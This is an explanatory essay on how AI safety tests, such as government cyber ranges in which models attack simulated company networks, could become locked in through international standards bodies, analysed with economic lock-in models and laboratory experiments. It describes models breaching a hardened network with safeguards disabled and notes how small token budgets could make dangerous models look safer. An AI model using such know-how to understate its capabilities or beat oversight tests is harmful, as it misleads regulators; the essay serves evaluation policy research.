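# How AI safety tests could become locked in through international standards bodies

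## Safety tests, standards bodies and lock-in

AI safety tests check whether an AI system can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks, or tends to behave dangerously without being asked to. The companies that build the strongest systems and a handful of government institutes run these tests, mostly using their own methods. International standards committees are now working on AI testing too, and some of their standards will carry legal weight in the European Union. This raises an old concern in economics called lock-in. Once enough people depend on a shared standard, they may keep using it after a better one appears, because switching is expensive, or pointless unless others switch too.

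### What a safety test consists of

A safety evaluation protocol is the full set of tasks, prompts, tools, scoring and reporting procedures used to test an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A recent example is Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated computer network for a model to attack. It is the subject of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's science department.

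*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on the machines. Each model started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and had a connection to the network but no login. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the main administrator account in the research section.

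Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Almost every detail of that set-up is a choice, and AISI made different choices a few months earlier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on an earlier range, The Last Ones. Here are the two protocols side by side, with effort measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

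| Choice | The Last Ones (April 2026) | Zero Energy (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | An attack on a hardened company network with no planted way in |
| Start and tools | Access to the network | A Kali Linux machine with network access and no login |
| Effort | 10 attempts for the leading models, up to 100 million tokens each | 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of 73 million tokens |
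| Scoring | Steps completed out of 32, and full solves | One password hash, recovered or not |
| Pass mark | None | None of AISI's own; OpenAI's "Critical" threshold served as a yardstick |
| Reporting | Average steps against tokens spent | Share of runs solved, time and cost per solve, a list of caveats |

A standard could lock in any of these rows. Effort is probably the easiest to overlook. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual budget is already large, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. Repeated attempts at the exam questions added 9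 points when the models got no feedback, and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right.

The team concludes that scores are "protocol-dependent", and that a fixed budget can understate ability more and more as models improve. Developers usually hope for a low score on tests for dangerous abilities, so a standard that sets a small budget could make each new generation of models look safer than it is.

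Scoring can change the results just as much. The security company Irregular also tested both models, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on one suite of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any task in the top difficulty class of another suite. On Zero Energy, the older model never succeeded and the newer one always did. Both sets of results can be right, since the tasks differ, but a regulator would see a gradual rise or a sudden jump depending on which set the rule was based on. Irregular has also published version 0.5 of a scoring scheme for whole attack scenarios, in *Introducing SOLVE+*, and a scheme like this can start a convention well before any committee meets.

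AISI also reported, according to Zorz, that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A reader who saw only "12 out of 12" would have understood the result rather differently.

### What counts as a standard

ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), better known as Guide 2, gives the usual definition of a standard. A standard is a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is meant for repeated use and aims to bring the best achievable order to a field. Zero Energy is not a standard in this sense because one institute wrote it for its own purposes.

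Some scholars prefer a wider definition. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, cite one that takes in rules from any expert body, if people follow them in practice. They reject it as too broad for their own study, and the narrow sense is the one to keep here too, with the reminder that a protocol which every laboratory copied would have much the same effect with no standards body involved. (A standards body is an organisation with formal rules for agreeing and publishing standards.)

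*Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian national standards body HZN, gives the same definition and adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". AI testing may not yet have any consolidated results.

*Standards for Global Markets* (Buthe, 2010) explains that a standard becomes binding only when a law or regulation uses it as its technical basis, which happens often and increasingly. A law can also refer to a standard without making it mandatory. Under a presumption of conformity, anyone who follows the named standard is taken to meet the law's requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

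Standards also differ in what they fix, and four kinds matter for AI safety tests:

- Terminology standards settle what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts, is one.
- Test-method standards settle how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers, among other things, statistical measures of bias in AI systems.
- Threshold standards settle what value a result must reach or stay below. In the Zero Energy case the only such line was OpenAI's own.
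- Management-system standards settle how an organisation runs a process, such as risk management, and leave the performance of its product alone. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, belongs here.

These four restrict companies to different degrees. A company with a certificate for its risk management could replace Zero Energy with a harder range next month and keep the certificate, if its process allows such changes. It could not make that switch and still comply with a test-method standard that named Zero Energy. A threshold means little without a specified test method, even though it looks like the strictest of the four. The same model may fall on one side of the threshold when tested with 64,000 tokens and on the other with 5 million.

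### The organisations

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers most of industry, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Roberts and Ziosi call these three bodies the "Big Three" of international standards. ITU's AI work has so far dealt mainly with the use of AI in networks.

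ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, since 1987, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards. SC 42 first met in April 2018, and its programme includes the testing of AI systems, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). At that time, its chair and manager both came from ANSI, the American member of ISO.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes European AI standards, including those that will give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Many of the European standards derive from ISO/IEC texts, and in 2022 ISO/IEC's SC 42 set up a group to look for projects the two committees could develop together.

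The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers who write the internet's technical protocols. It is relevant here mostly because its members have spent decades trying to replace protocols that many people already use.

The national AI institutes, which include AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are newer organisations that test models and publish methods but are not standards bodies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings them together. The institutes' guidance and benchmarks, like those of industry consortia, often do a similar job to formal standards. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed gave this overlap as one reason why few companies adopt formal standards.

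### Four problems that standards address

How hard it is to get people to follow a standard depends on what the standard is for. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, each person gains by doing what the others do. A telephone that can call every other telephone is more useful than one that can call only its own make, so once a standard exists, hardly anyone wants to leave it. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as pollution, everyone would be better off if all complied, but each does better by cheating. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, concludes that standards for coordination problems mostly need no outside enforcement, while standards for prisoner's dilemmas must be enforced by law, contract or certification.

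The other distinction is between the effects that physical things and technologies have on outsiders and the effects that public policies have on them. Together the two distinctions give four problems, for which Roberts and Ziosi supply examples:

1. Technological interconnection, where things must fit together or they do not work. Railway gauges are the classic case.
2. Transactions, where shared contracts and procedures make it easier to do business. AI has a few of these, such as licences that state the terms for sharing a model.
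3. Physical externalities, where one party's conduct directly harms or benefits others, as with pollution.
4. Policy externalities, where the laws of one jurisdiction affect people in another. Companies outside the EU that follow EU rules anyway are an example.

Safety tests for AI fall mostly under physical and policy externalities. The physical externality arises when a company saves money and time by testing carelessly, while the people whose networks its model might attack bear much of the risk. If governments respond with different testing rules, they create a policy externality, because each set of rules also affects developers in other countries. Unlike railways, which need a common gauge to connect, two companies' models can work without a common hacking test.

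This placement makes the worry about lock-in less obvious than it first seems. The familiar examples of lock-in depend on network effects, where each user of a standard gains when others use the same one, and for a safety test these effects are fairly weak at first. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that adoption of international AI standards was low, and a standard that few people use does not lock anybody in.

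Government enforcement could still create a network effect later, making something like the pollution case more like the telephone case. If three governments agree to accept results from the same hacking test, which is called mutual recognition, a developer pays for one test instead of three. A fourth government saves itself work by joining. If any of the four then moves to a better test on its own, its developers have to pay for a second test.

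A similar but weaker effect occurs over time. McFadyen and colleagues advise testers to compare model generations at matched budgets, over a wide shared range. That is good advice, but it also gives testers a reason to keep using the old settings.

### Standardisation, path dependence and lock-in

It helps to keep three situations apart, because people tend to slide from the harmless one to the harmful one without noticing.

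In ordinary standardisation, people agree on one way of doing something because uniformity is useful, and they revise it when it no longer meets their needs. AISI's changes to its own tests show how easy revision can be when nobody else has to agree. In April the institute wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. AISI then reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. Harder ranges followed within months, without any certificate lapsing or any treaty partner objecting.

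A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. If the first regulator to need a hacking test had picked The Last Ones because it was available, and other regulators had copied that choice, timing would have determined which test they all used. This can be harmless, as when the early option is as good as the others. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right.

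Lock-in occurs when users stay with a standard, even if a better one exists, because switching is difficult or requires others to switch too. The installed base, meaning the existing users, equipment, training and records that depend on the standard, keeps them there. Staying can be sensible, for example when a new test is only slightly better and every laboratory would have to rebuild its tools and discard years of comparable results to use it. Lock-in is harmful when the benefits of a better test would outweigh all the losses from switching and people still don't switch. For safety tests, those benefits include preventing harm from dangerous models that pass the old test, and most of the people who would suffer that harm are not on the committee that sets the standard.

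It is also hard to predict which way an outdated test will err. A law written in April 2026 might have failed any model that completed The Last Ones even once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would have failed, and so would OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Before long, the rule might have failed every leading model, without distinguishing those that can beat only a weak network from those that can beat a hardened one. Governments would then have felt pressure to waive it. A test with a small fixed token budget would err the other way and pass too many models. Even the people who build these tests can misjudge how long they will last. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

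Three questions remain. How do standards for AI testing spread, and when do they become too hard to abandon? Who decides what goes into them and when to replace them? Does locking in a test early make AI safer or less safe?

Informed people disagree on the last of these. Cihon argued in 2019 for engaging early, so that legitimate ground rules would exist before competition between countries and companies intensified. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave the "leading edge" to newer and more agile partners. A range that models solved the first time AISI used it is surely at the leading edge. But the rows of the table above need not all be standardised at the same time. McFadyen and colleagues propose requiring testers to report ability at several token budgets, and that rule could outlast many generations of hacking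 tasks.

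## Economic models of lock-in applied to a safety test

Economists have modeled lock-in since at least the early 1980s, with keyboards, computers and telephone networks in mind. Applying their models to AI safety tests can show how big a lead one test needs before a better one can no longer displace it, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Arthur's model, with numbers

W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a later version in 1989. In the model, two technologies compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them, the R type, lean towards technology A, and the rest, the S type, lean towards B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people choose it.

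Suppose A and B are two hacking tests, and the adopters are laboratories, regulators and auditors. The payoffs might be these:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier user of A | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier user of B |
| S type | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier user of A | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier user of B |

At first, all adopters follow their own preferences, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Suppose A has 9 users and B has 4. The next S adopter would get 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 from A and 10 + 2 = 12 from B, and so chooses A despite their own preference for B. R adopters already prefer A. Each new user now makes A more attractive, so nobody chooses B again.

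The turning point is a lead of more than 4 users. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix, gives the general formula, which divides the adopter's preference gap by the value of each earlier user. Here that is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The same holds if B gets ahead.

If an adopter facing an exact tie follows their own taste, the process ends when either side leads by 5, which takes 25 adopters on average. A's chance of taking over is (A's lead + 5) / 10, which is 50% at the start and 60% if the first adopter is an R adopter.

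Then let someone improve B, so that it is worth 3 more to everybody. R adopters now value B at 11 and A at 10, before counting other users, and S adopters value B at 13 and A at 8. S adopters will take A only if its lead is more than 5 / 0.5 = 10. What happens next depends on when the improvement comes:

| A's lead when B improves | Chance that A still takes over |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 40% |
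| 8 | 70% |
| 11 or more | 100% |

Once A leads by 5, every new adopter chooses it, so six more adopters bring the lead to 11. Nobody picks B after that, even though both types would be better off if the earlier users had all been on B. For example, with 15 users on A and 4 on B, the next S adopter gets 15.5 from A, but would get 22.5 from B if all 19 were on it.

Arthur concludes that small subsidies or taxes have no effect once this has happened. In the example, when A leads by 20, a government would have to pay an S adopter more than 5 to choose the improved B and an R adopter more than 9, and both amounts rise with each new adopter. A government that knows which option it wants should steer adopters toward it from the start, but Arthur admits that governments often don't know which to favor.

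He also thought the most common real case differed slightly from his model. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time and cannot abandon it when those conditions change. A safety test written for last year's models seems to fit this pattern.

The result depends on strong assumptions, most of which Arthur points out. Adopters cannot wait, and they ignore what later adopters will do. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price. The supply of new adopters never runs out, and each one makes the chosen technology more valuable. If these gains level off, both options can survive. If an option gets worse with use, adopters drift back to the other and the two share the market. A popular safety test might well get worse with use, because its tasks can leak into companies' training data.

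The amount each earlier user adds, 0.5, matters most. If it were only 0.05, a test's lead would have to exceed 40 users before everyone followed, and there may not be 40 independent adopters of a test for the most capable AI systems.

### Expectations

Arthur's adopters look only at past choices, but real adopters also guess what others will do. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) builds its model around those guesses. Buyers first estimate how large each firm's network will be, and firms then decide how much to sell. Each buyer will pay up to a basic valuation plus the value of the expected network. An outcome counts as an equilibrium only if the buyers' guesses turn out to be correct.

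Several guesses about the size of each firm's network can come true. In their model, a firm's price equals the highest basic valuation, plus the value of its expected network, minus the total sales of all firms. For example, two firms might have identical products and no production costs, with a highest basic valuation of 10 and a network of 11 users worth 12 to each member. If everyone expects the first firm to serve the whole market, it sells 11 units at a price of 10 + 12 − 11 = 11. The second firm, with an expected network of zero, could charge only 10 − 11 = −1, so it sells nothing. If everyone instead expects the second firm to serve the whole market, the same arithmetic applies with the firms reversed.

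When the products are compatible, all users belong to one network, and there is only one equilibrium, in which the firms sell equal amounts. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

For safety tests, compatibility could mean a reliable way to convert scores on one test into scores on another, or an agreement to accept a pass on either test. A testing company whose protocol everybody expects to become the standard has little reason to help provide compatibility. Expectations could also decide the outcome very early, because a credible report that the European Union was about to name protocol A as the standard might persuade developers to choose it when hardly anyone was using it yet.

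### Excess inertia and excess momentum

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys two decades of work, much of it by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, on whether people stick to an old standard for too long once it has an installed base. In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, users choose one after another and know each other's preferences. If everyone would gain from a new standard, the first user adopts it, knowing that the second will follow, and so on. Farrell and Klemperer find this fairly convincing for two users but much less so for many, because the first user has to rely on a long chain of reasoning about other people's reasoning. A large user can start the process more easily than a small one.

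Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied transitions that take time. The first users to switch are incompatible with everyone else until the others follow, so they bear more than their share of the burden. This can lead to excess inertia, in which users don't switch even though switching would be better overall. Economists compare them to hungry penguins at the edge of the ice, each reluctant to enter the water first in case there is a predator.

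Even slight uncertainty about timing can stop a switch that everyone wants. In a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz that Farrell and Klemperer describe, each user sets a date for switching, and the actual dates slip a little at random. Suppose two regulators each get a benefit of 9 a year if both use the old test and 10 if both use the new one. A regulator alone on the old test gets 7, and one alone on the new test gets 3. During a short delay, a regulator that would otherwise have switched first gains 9 − 3 = 6 a year, while one that would have switched second loses 10 − 7 = 3 a year. Delay is therefore worthwhile for a regulator whenever its chance of being first is above one in three. The two regulators' chances add up to one, so at least one of them always wants to postpone its date a little, and the switch never happens.

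The opposite problem, excess momentum, gets less attention. Suppose three countries already use protocol A and cannot change, while three others are about to choose. Protocol B is better for the newcomers by 4 each, but they lose 3 each by using a different protocol from the first three. They choose B and gain 1 each. The original three also lose 3 each, so the six countries together are worse off by 6. Farrell and Saloner call the original users "stranded". Farrell and Klemperer show that when there are only two groups and the second coordinates well, excess momentum can occur but excess inertia cannot.

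So the theory does not show that people generally keep old standards too long, though they do often keep them, for good or bad reasons. Farrell and Klemperer repeat a rule of thumb from Intel's Andy Grove that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better". The models count only payoffs to the standard's users, but a safety test exists mainly to benefit people who never use it. If B catches dangerous models that A misses, inertia does more harm than the regulators' own payoffs suggest. If B is only cheaper to run, momentum does more harm than those payoffs suggest.

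### Committees, rival governments and friendly standards bodies

When each party is waiting for another to adopt a standard first, they can negotiate before anyone commits. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares this kind of committee with a market, in which one party commits and hopes the rest will follow. In the paper's model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even allowing for the delay. A hybrid, in which members negotiate but may also go ahead alone, does better still.

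This favours bodies like SC 42, up to a point. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) treat consensus standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own proposal until the others give up. The delay can help select better proposals, but an immediate random choice is sometimes better. A neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is best. Delay has a further drawback in AI testing, because a test as short-lived as Zero Energy could be out of date before a committee had agreed on the text.

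Committees have a harder time when members all want a common standard but disagree about which. If the United States and the EU both use protocol A, the United States might get a benefit of 3 and the EU 2. If both use protocol B, those benefits are reversed, and if they use different protocols, neither gets anything. Once both have adopted a protocol, neither gains by switching alone. Better information will not settle which protocol to choose, because neither side is mistaken. In global communications, national power has decided such contests. Governments set up international regimes for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, where no government could decide alone how to divide the benefits, and the rules later changed as the balance of power changed. They created no regime for radio broadcasting or for remote sensing (observing the Earth from above), where power was lopsided and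 they did not agree on basic principles. On this view, a common AI test might last only as long as the balance of power behind it.

Supporters of a proposal can also choose which body to take it to. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse that choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. A sponsor picks a certifier, which studies the proposal and then endorses it, rejects it or asks for changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A strict certifier is less likely to endorse a proposal, but its endorsement persuades more users. Sponsors of attractive standards can therefore go to a sponsor-friendly body and concede little, while sponsors of weaker ones need a strict body's approval to persuade users. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found a matching pattern in data on real standards bodies, where friendlier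 bodies tended to have better standards.

That is a surprisingly benign picture of forum shopping, and it probably doesn't carry over to safety tests. In the model, users discipline the sponsor because they can refuse to adopt the standard. The developers who use a safety test may like it because it is easy to pass, and the public has no say in its adoption. If a law accepted standards from any recognised body, developers would have little reason to seek out a strict one. A regulator that looked closely at where each standard came from could restore some of the discipline.

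### QWERTY, and whether lock-in is a failure

The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys in 1873 to stop the type bars from jamming, and the Remington sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of the typewriters. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. The Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932 and reportedly 35% faster, never caught on.

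The economic historian Paul David made QWERTY the standard example of path dependence in 1985. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, lists his three conditions for it: parts that depend on one another, increasing returns, and investments that are nearly impossible to reverse. The keyboard seems to meet all three, since a typist's training is useful only on a matching machine.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the QWERTY story since 1990. Their general objection appears in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995), which separates three degrees of path dependence:

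- In the first degree, early events affect the outcome but do no harm, as with driving on the left.
- In the second, people regret the outcome and would find it costly to change, but they could not have known better when they chose.
- In the third, the outcome is inefficient and people could have avoided it. A workable way to recognise and reach a better outcome existed, and they did not take it.

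Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a failure, and they doubt that it happens much. By this measure, choosing QWERTY in 1873 was not a failure, because the Dvorak keyboard did not exist until 1932. After that, if Dvorak typists really were 35% faster, an employer could have retrained its typists and kept the gain without waiting for other firms to switch. It is hard to believe that employers everywhere overlooked this for decades, so either the gain was smaller than reported or retraining cost more.

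David's reply was partly about definitions. He defined path dependence as a property of processes that are contingent and cannot be reversed, whether or not they end in waste, so showing that QWERTY is a decent keyboard would not refute the idea. Arthur's claim was also about what can happen. The 1983 paper treats whether the results apply to any part of the real economy as an empirical question, and a profile on the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page makes only the modest claim that the winner "need not be the best".

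These replies keep the theory viable, but they don't establish how often serious lock-in occurs. The evidence Farrell and Klemperer review is mixed. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the winners in computer software were the products that reviewers rated highest. Bresnahan and Greenstein replied that this was true only when the market was wide open. Farrell and Klemperer add that case studies can rarely settle whether a past outcome was inefficient.

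Sholes could not have known that typewriter jamming would stop being a problem. A committee that standardizes an AI hacking test today, however, knows that such tests can become too easy within months. If it makes the test hard to replace anyway, it cannot later claim that the problem was unforeseeable, and the loss would be of the third degree under Liebowitz and Margolis's strict criterion.

The usual remedy for lock-in is for the owner of a better product to pay people to switch early and earn the money back later. Arthur left out this possibility by assuming that nobody owned either technology. The remedy is weaker for safety tests. A firm could own a better test and sell it, but most of the test's value would go to people who are not the firm's customers. The firm might therefore never earn enough to pay for the switch, though a government could pay instead.

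### What could hold a safety test in place

AI models work without a common test, so any network effect must have another source. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish network effects, which arise when a user wants to be compatible with others, from switching costs, which arise when a user wants their own choices over time to be compatible. As a rough guide, there is a network effect if a newcomer with no history prefers the popular test because it is popular, and a switching cost if an existing user would find it costly to leave a test even if nobody else used it.

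None of these economists was writing about AI tests, so the sorting below is an inference from their definitions.

| Force | Network effect? | Switching cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable scores | Yes, between developers | Yes, for one developer's own record |
| Mutual recognition | Yes, the clearest case | Some, for existing approvals |
| Trained auditors | Yes, indirect | Yes, retraining |
| Software tools | Yes, indirect | Yes, rebuilding |
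| Legal presumption | No | Partly; mostly a reward for one option |
| Liability | Yes, where courts look at common practice | Some |

A score is more informative when other models have been run on the same test, so new users tend to choose the test that is already popular. A long record of old scores also discourages existing users from switching, though perhaps less than it would in other fields. A laboratory can run an old model on a new test, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, if it still has the model and can pay for the computing, whereas an examination board cannot retest its students from ten years ago. Running a few models on both tests also gives a rough conversion between their scores, much like the converters that Farrell and Klemperer mention as a way to overcome inertia.

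Mutual recognition is most like a telephone network, because each government that joins makes the shared test more valuable. But governments create this effect by agreement, so they can change its design. If they recognised any test that met stated criteria, each new member would make meeting the criteria more valuable, without favouring a particular test. The number of adopters also matters. Arthur modelled an endless line of small adopters, whereas a dozen governments can meet and agree to switch tests on the same day, provided they want the same replacement.

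Auditors resemble the mechanics in one of Katz and Shapiro's examples, in which foreign cars at first sold poorly because few garages knew how to repair them. The more users a test has, the more people are trained to run it and the cheaper audits become. This is an indirect network effect, because each new user benefits the others by increasing the supply of auditors. Auditors also face a switching cost. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting capital equipment. An audit firm's checklists, report templates and habits of judgement would fit that description, and a new test could make many of them worthless.

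A widely used safety test attracts tools that run it, score it and report the results, much as a popular computer attracts programs. Each laboratory also builds its own connections to these tools. How much harder this makes a particular test to replace depends on the tools. If one framework can run many tests, users may depend heavily on the framework but still replace the tests inside it quite easily.

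Unlike a network effect, a legal presumption of conformity benefits a developer who follows the named standard even if nobody else does, though the two are easy to confuse. In Arthur's model, the presumption would raise the basic payoff of A and leave the 0.5 unchanged. A presumption worth 3 to every adopter would exactly cancel the 3-point improvement in B, which could keep a worse test in use without any network effect. But the authority that named the standard could in principle remove the whole advantage by naming another, which no one can do for a keyboard.

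Liability may be the least noticed of the six. Where courts judge a company's care partly by what others in the industry do, running the common test gives some legal protection, and that protection grows as more companies run it. A developer that switches to a better but unfamiliar test and then has an accident may find it harder to show that it took care than one that ran the common test. This network effect discourages developers from being the first to switch.

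Most of these forces are weak today, but several could strengthen together if governments recognise each other's results. Arthur's formula suggests that the change could be abrupt. Suppose recognition and the audit trade around it raise the value of each earlier user from 0.05 to 0.5. The lead needed for lock-in would then fall from more than 40 users to more than 4. A test with a five-user lead, previously too small for lock-in, would become locked in without gaining any users.

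### The value of waiting

Adopters in Arthur's model have to choose a technology as soon as they enter the market, but a standards committee can wait, which is valuable when a better test may be coming.

Suppose a standards committee can adopt protocol A now or wait a year to see whether a better protocol, B, arrives. Testing without a common standard gives a benefit of 8 a year, making A the standard raises this to 10, and making B the standard would raise it to 13. Over five years, adopting A now and keeping it gives a total of 50. Waiting gives 60 if B arrives after the first year, or 48 if it doesn't and the committee adopts A then.

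If switching from A to B later would cost more than the 12 it would gain, users who adopt A now will stay with it, so waiting is better whenever the chance of B is more than one in six. If switching would cost only 6, waiting is better only if that chance is more than one in three. If it would cost 2 or less, waiting is never better, and the committee should adopt A now and replace it if B becomes available.

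The case for waiting is much weaker if there would be no testing without a standard. The first year of waiting then gives nothing, and even with prohibitive switching costs, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of B is above five in six. People who want standards quickly and people who want to wait may partly be disagreeing about how much testing would happen without a standard. The leading developers and institutes already test without a formal one, which favours waiting. The best argument against waiting is that some developers would test only if required to.

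The answer also differs between parts of a protocol. The chance that a better set of hacking tasks appears within a year is surely far above one in six. The chance is much lower for a rule about reporting results at several token budgets, and the switching cost is probably small too.

The calculation leaves out the risk that one protocol may build up a decisive lead while the committee waits, because laboratories and regulators go on choosing tests. Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a new product in advance can be critical to whether an innovation succeeds. Announcing a credible date for a better test might similarly stop people from committing to the old one.

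Participants can also become more committed to their positions over time, which is a reason to start the discussion early. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) finds that formal standard-setting can be far too slow when participants hold out for their favourite proposals, and discusses an early start as one way to reduce the delay. Farrell and Simcoe likewise expect shorter delays when participants have less of a vested interest in the result, which is presumably the case before they have built products and training courses around one test. The committee could start early and still leave the test's tasks out of the standard until it has some reason to think they will last.

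## Laboratory experiments on groups choosing a shared standard

The economic models show how people could get stuck with the worse of two standards, but not how often they do. Historical cases are weak evidence because people still argue about which standard was better, for example whether Dvorak typists were faster. In a laboratory, the experimenter can make one option better by setting what people are paid, and can repeat the experiment dozens of times.

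### A worse platform with a head start

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether groups would settle on the worse of two options when conditions favored it. Eighty participants, in groups of four, chose between two platforms resembling rival marketplaces. Each contest lasted 15 periods, and only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five. Each participant played three contests in changing groups, for a total of 60 contests.

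Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers, and players wanted to be on the same platform as the other type. In one version, each player earned 9 points a period, after an access fee, if all four used the better platform, and 7 if all four used the worse one. A player who moved to the better platform alone earned 1.

No group got stuck on the worse platform. The better platform had 90% of the market after four periods, even when it arrived second and cost more, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck was mostly "in the minds of theorists".

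That conclusion now looks too confident. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway, who each played 45 periods. With the original payoffs they got much the same result. They then raised one number in each payoff table, the amount earned by a player who is, for example, the only seller on the worse platform when both buyers are there too. In one table it rose from 13 points to 24 before the fee. No group could settle in that position, because the other seller would want to join at once, so standard theory predicts that the change should make no difference.

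It made a large one. These are the average shares of choices that went to the better platform in the last contest, for that payoff table:

| Payoffs | Better platform had the head start | Worse platform had the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 93% |
| One number raised | 51% | 24% |

The head start seems to have mattered, contrary to what Hossain and Morgan found, although each figure comes from only four or five groups. The platform with the head start also differed in price, but price made no clear difference elsewhere in the experiment.

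The groups in the bottom row did not settle on the worse platform either. With the raised payoff, players changed platform from one period to the next 27% of the time, compared with 4% with the original payoffs. The equivalent in AI testing would be laboratories that keep switching between tests because each one occasionally offers somebody an unusually good deal. They would be failing to agree on a standard, which is a different problem from lock-in.

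Players in both experiments could also change platform every period without losing anything they had built up. The experiments therefore tested whether expectations alone can keep people on a worse standard. They did not test the effects of retraining costs or old records. The established option did better when earlier buyers had already committed. In *Experimental Evidence on Product Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (2003), over 80% of second-stage buyers chose a technology that already had a strong network, though it usually cost more. Some of them were surely right to, since a large network is worth paying for. In *Adoption of a New Payment Method*, Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2017) had participants choose between an old payment method and a new one that was better for the group. Either could win, depending on the fixed fee for accepting the new method and what the other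 participants did.

### Groups that sink together

A much gloomier result had been famous for two decades by then. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 14 to 16 people in a group and had each of them pick a number from 1 to 7. The payoffs follow a simple formula:

payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

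Everyone gets 1.30 if all pick 7 and 0.70 if all pick 1, but someone who picks 7 when another person picks 1 gets only 0.10. The group played ten rounds, and choices soon fell to 1, the worst of the seven outcomes in which nobody gains by changing only their own number. *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), lists several teams that found the same decline.

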